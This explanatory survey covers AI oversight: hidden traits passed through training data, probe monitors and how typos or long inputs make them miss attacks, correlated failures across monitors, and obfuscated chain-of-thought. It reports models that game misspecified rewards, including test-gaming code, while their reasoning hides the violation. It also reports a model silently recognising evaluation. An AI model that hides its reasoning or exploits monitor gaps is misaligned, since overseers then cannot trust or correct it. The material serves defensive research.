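If the trait and the skill vary independently, this amounts to dividing each direction's average by its variance. For example, four tasks might change the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along a skill's direction. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4, so dividing the averages by them gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

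Egan and colleagues used ten tasks, including continuing lists of minerals, writing code and summarising news. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's update. This removed the animal preference with little effect on performance. Pushing much further along the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could use these mentions to identify the trait.

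The method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a developer has to inspect the result. The tests covered only animal preferences in one model with rank-8 LoRA. They also used the same trait prompt for every task, which may make the assumption of a consistent trait more likely to hold than in practice.

In November 2026, Amjith and colleagues introduced a simpler method that needs only one student and the original model. Their "weight lens" measures how strongly the student's LoRA update writes along the residual stream direction of each of 12,688 English words. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. When another word ranked first, it was usually a related one, such as "kitten" for cat students. The method also separated students with a trait from students without one almost perfectly.

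The lens detected traits that an ordinary test of behaviour would have missed. When Amjith and colleagues used students to interpret prompts for an image generator, students with a favourite colour produced barely more of it than the original model did, but the lens ranked that colour first for 14 of 15 of these students. But these traits all have short names, and neither detection method has been tried on a conditional behaviour that no single word describes, such as Madl's sycophancy.

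## What leakage means for monitoring and modular oversight

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI warns that researchers do not yet understand the limits of many monitoring techniques well. Some of these limits come from assumptions about where information is and is not. When such an assumption fails, the overseer may miss something, but may also gain another place to look.

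### Reading one position

Many monitors are probes that read only the vector at the last token of the user's message. They rely on attention to bring everything important to that position.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested such a probe with ordinary typing mistakes. They trained it on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious messages from benign ones, using about 168,000 messages from 29 datasets. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 percent of benign messages, the probe caught 97.4 percent of malicious ones. They then added about three small mistakes per message, such as a wrong letter or a period in place of a question mark. These mistakes rarely changed what a message meant, but the probe caught only 85.4 percent of the altered malicious messages.

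A typo rotates the vector at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15 percent of that within about ten tokens. A typo near the end of a message therefore disturbs the one vector that the probe reads. David and colleagues reduced the loss in detection from 12 points to 0.6 by running the same short text after each message, in a separate copy of the model's stored state, and reading the probe there. Averaging over the last 16 positions instead reduced the loss to 0.9 points.

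Pooling over positions helped less when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. The best pooled probes lost about 3.8 points, but one that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8, more than the single-position probe's 6.9. Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than typos. When they left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it without adding typos, accuracy fell from over 99 percent to between 77 and 81 percent across five kinds of probe.

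### More places to read the same information

Mixing between positions also helps monitors. If the content of a sentence reaches the period after it, a monitor can find that content at the words or at the period.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes that read every position of the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The tests included harmful requests placed among very long stretches of code, and ordinary requests padded with code to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The table gives error rates in percent. The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

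| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary inputs | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average of all positions | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| Highest-scoring single positions | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

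Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long inputs because it dilutes the signal. Suppose an input has 900,000 tokens, of which 90 belong to a harmful request and score 5 each, while the rest score −0.1. The average is about −0.0995, so the probe does not trigger. Taking the highest score avoids this, but it lets any single position cause a false alarm. If each of 900,000 positions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, about 59 percent of harmless inputs would trigger the probe. Averaging over a ten-token window is a compromise, since one odd token cannot easily raise the average of ten.

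The window probe still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested, but in their results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than any probe. When they sent the 8 percent of inputs on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

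Pooling across tokens does not always improve a probe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.952 for probes at the last token, 0.853 for an average over all tokens and 0.885 for the maximum. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes for errors in a prompt peaked at 0.991 with the last token and 0.986 with averaging. In the earliest layer, however, the averaging probe scored about 0.91 while the last-token probe was near chance. This would be expected if attention takes several layers to bring the evidence to the end of the prompt.

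Monitors can also read several layers at once. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 1.4 percent of recorded attacks succeeded against a probe that read all layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. Such a probe adds little computation because it reads vectors the model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

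### Components that seem inactive

An overseer with limited time may watch only the components that have large effects and treat the rest as uninvolved. This is often reasonable. In the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied, removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights barely changed the loss.

Ablating components one at a time fails when several can do the same job, because removing any one of them then has little effect. But testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 10,296 ablations, and testing every possible group is infeasible because there are 2¹⁴⁴ of them. Researchers therefore need another way to choose which heads to test together, such as looking for strong coupling between their weights.

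A component can also convey information by staying silent. Suppose that a head responds to an opening bracket, and that 10 percent of texts contain one. Whether the head is active carries

0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

per text on average, even though the head is silent in nine texts out of ten. Later components can use its silence as evidence that there is no bracket. Ablating the head on one of these texts changes nothing, because its output is already close to zero. To find out whether the silence matters, a researcher has to patch in the output that the head produces on a text with a bracket.

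### Deleted modules and missing words

Some overseers check which parameters a developer removed instead of what knowledge remains in the model. Deleting the parameters reserved for a subject may leave much of the knowledge of that subject behind, as it did in the models that Jin and colleagues edited. A low score on a test of the subject would not be enough to show that the knowledge is gone either, because it may return after a little fine-tuning. Overseers should compare how quickly the model relearns the subject with how quickly a model learns it for the first time.

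Removing a word from training data is weak evidence that the trained model doesn't favour it, since Madl's student models learned to favour an excluded word through related ones. Developers therefore have to test the student itself, preferably by comparing it with a student whose teacher lacked the preference. They should also record which model wrote their training text, because traits pass through unrelated data most easily between copies of the same model.

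### Rewarding the answer and reading the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative might train only on final answers, expecting this not to affect the reasoning text.

The same weights produce both, however. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several attempts at each task and learns from their rewards. The update that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use is, in simplified form,

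Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(zᵢₜ), summed over attempts i and tokens t,

where π(zᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t of attempt i, and Aᵢ is the reward for that attempt minus the group's average. The sum includes the tokens of the reasoning as well as those of the answer. Suppose that two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so every token in the two successful attempts gets a weight of 0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If the successful attempts happened to contain vague reasoning, training makes vague reasoning more likely, even though the reward depended only on the answers. Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the sum would not fully prevent this, because the answer tokens would still change weights that the model also uses for reasoning.

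Yan and Hewitt cite Drori and colleagues (2025) among several groups whose work shows that reasoning can become obfuscated when training applies pressure from a monitor. Their own experiments involve no monitor during training. They gave three models rewards that conflicted with the stated task:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward favoured longer answers.
- The prompt asked for a judgement of two responses that people had rated equally, but the reward favoured the one from Gemini over the one from Claude.
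- The prompt asked for correct code, but the reward favoured code that passed some tests and failed at least one.

After training, the models followed the reward instead of the task in at least 93 percent of cases on the first two tasks and 59 to 67 percent on coding. Control models with the correct reward never did this on the first two tasks, but did in 11 to 15 percent of cases on coding. A language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the violations on average. On the first task, a model could discuss how to stay within the word limit and then write an answer three times too long, while in other cases the reasoning collapsed.

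Training on answers can therefore change the reasoning, but it can also change the behaviour while the reasoning still describes the original task. Either result misleads the overseer. The rewards in this experiment openly contradicted the prompts, which makes the results easy to interpret, but most accidental flaws in a reward are less extreme.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy works without anyone knowing the flaw in advance. They show a language model a range of attempts with their rewards and ask it to describe what earns a high reward. They keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn the reward, then add it to the prompts during training. The trained models mention the real reward much more often in their reasoning. Average monitorability scores on two measures, each running from 0 to 1, started at 0.13 and 0.17 and rose by 0.24 and 0.42. This is a large improvement, but many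 violations would still go unnoticed.

Other groups train the connection between reasoning and answer directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) penalises a model for acting on a cue in the prompt without saying so, and for saying that it relies on the cue but not acting on it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) finds that its training makes reasoning a more faithful account of the final action. Rewarding longer reasoning did equally well in only one setting and gave no improvement on safety benchmarks. Using a monitor's verdict as a reward risks teaching the model what satisfies that particular monitor. Tests with a different monitor, on behaviour absent from training, would help rule this out.

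The vectors may contain information that the text leaves out. Brauer and colleagues recovered hidden arithmetic from the vectors at filler tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method, which trains one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. This works only if the words carry information about the vector. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but had not said so. The training does not reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

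In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such work priority because models do more of their thinking without writing it down as they improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already builds production monitors on tools that translate internal vectors into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

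### Two monitors that miss the same cases

An overseer who distrusts any single monitor may use two. How much the second one adds depends on whether it catches the cases that the first one misses. If the monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of dangerous cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous cases, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each square root is √0.09 = 0.3, so their product is 0.09. With no correlation, 1 percent of dangerous cases get past both monitors. With a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The second monitor then catches only 45 percent of the cases the first one misses, instead of 90 percent.

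In this example, improving each monitor helps more than making the monitors more diverse. Halving the correlation to 0.25 would lower the joint miss rate to 3.25 percent. Halving each monitor's own miss rate to 5 percent, with the correlation still at 0.5, would lower the joint rate to about 2.6 percent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 open models. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. This happened for 13.3 percent of false claims when they used the models' text answers, and for 9.1 percent when they used probes on the models' internal vectors, set to accept the same share of claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent because the probes were more accurate. The correlation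 term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent.

Choosing models from different families also helped less than one might expect. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Adding more monitors cannot make up for a high correlation. The average of n equally correlated estimates is worth

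n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' estimates of unknown quantities. Thirty such estimates are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.7. These were numerical estimates, so the exact figure does not carry over to monitors.

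Both of these studies compared different models. Two checks on one model might share even more errors, because they can depend on the same vectors or the same misleading text. The closest evidence, from Cunningham and colleagues, is more encouraging. They compared a probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 with separate classifiers that read its conversations. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights were nearly as good. Two checks probably make more independent errors when they read different kinds of evidence than when they read the same text.

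Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This test detected 30 to 78 percent of shared errors in text answers and 5 to 77 percent in probes, depending on the dataset and the type of probe. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without the right answers these look the same as cases where both models are correct.

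How an operator connects two monitors matters as much as their correlation. The figures of 1 and 5.5 percent apply when either monitor can stop a case by itself. In a simple cascade, the second monitor receives only the cases the first one flags, and the system stops a case only if both flag it. The cascade's miss rate is the sum of the two monitors' miss rates minus the share of cases that both miss. For two monitors that each miss 10 percent, this is 19 percent if they are independent and 14.5 percent if their misses correlate at 0.5, so correlation reduces misses in a cascade. Designers set the first stage's threshold low to avoid losing cases there. In a trial of Cunningham and colleagues' final system on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged only 0.05 percent.

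### What a claim of separation needs

A claim that two components are separate should state which information must not reach which component, and on which inputs. For example, "No text in an email changes which task the assistant performs" is specific enough to test, while "The assistant keeps instructions and data apart" is too vague. If the component may properly carry related information, as a unit for wing colour carries information about species, the claim also needs a baseline for how much to expect without leakage.

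Oversight that relies on components being separate needs either a limit on how much information could pass between them or a measurement of how much does. The best limit is zero, guaranteed by the network's design, as with the causal mask. If the design doesn't rule out leakage, the precision of a channel can still set a limit, because a number stored in 16 bits cannot convey more than 16 bits of information. A failed probe does not set a limit, since a better probe might succeed.

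A limit in bits also determines how well anyone could read the information. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, a reader with an error rate of e needs at least

1 − e · log₂(1/e) − (1 − e) · log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits.

If a component carries at most 0.01 bits of information about the answer, nobody can read the answer from that component with more than about 56 percent accuracy. But a thousand uses at 0.01 bits each could convey 10 bits in total, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

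The last requirement is a causal test, such as the noninterference test. If changing the forbidden information changes the component or the final output, researchers remove or swap the suspected carrier and check that the transfer stops while the intended behaviour continues. Finding no change is informative only if there are enough trials. If 300 independent trials show no change, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and this limit applies only to the kinds of input tested.

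Suppose an operator claims that one customer's text cannot affect another's answer, but the model uses Expert Choice routing. The routing cutoffs depend on all the text in a batch, so one customer's text can change how another's is routed. The operator cannot support the claim until it replaces these cutoffs with fixed thresholds. It can then test for batch invariance to check for any other leaks between customers.

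An overseer who relies on a model's reasoning text needs evidence that information about the model's behaviour reaches the text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. Yan and Hewitt's design allows a causal test, because their paired models start from the same weights and differ only in their training reward. If a monitor cannot tell from the reasoning which reward a model received, the reasoning does not show what the model learned from that reward.
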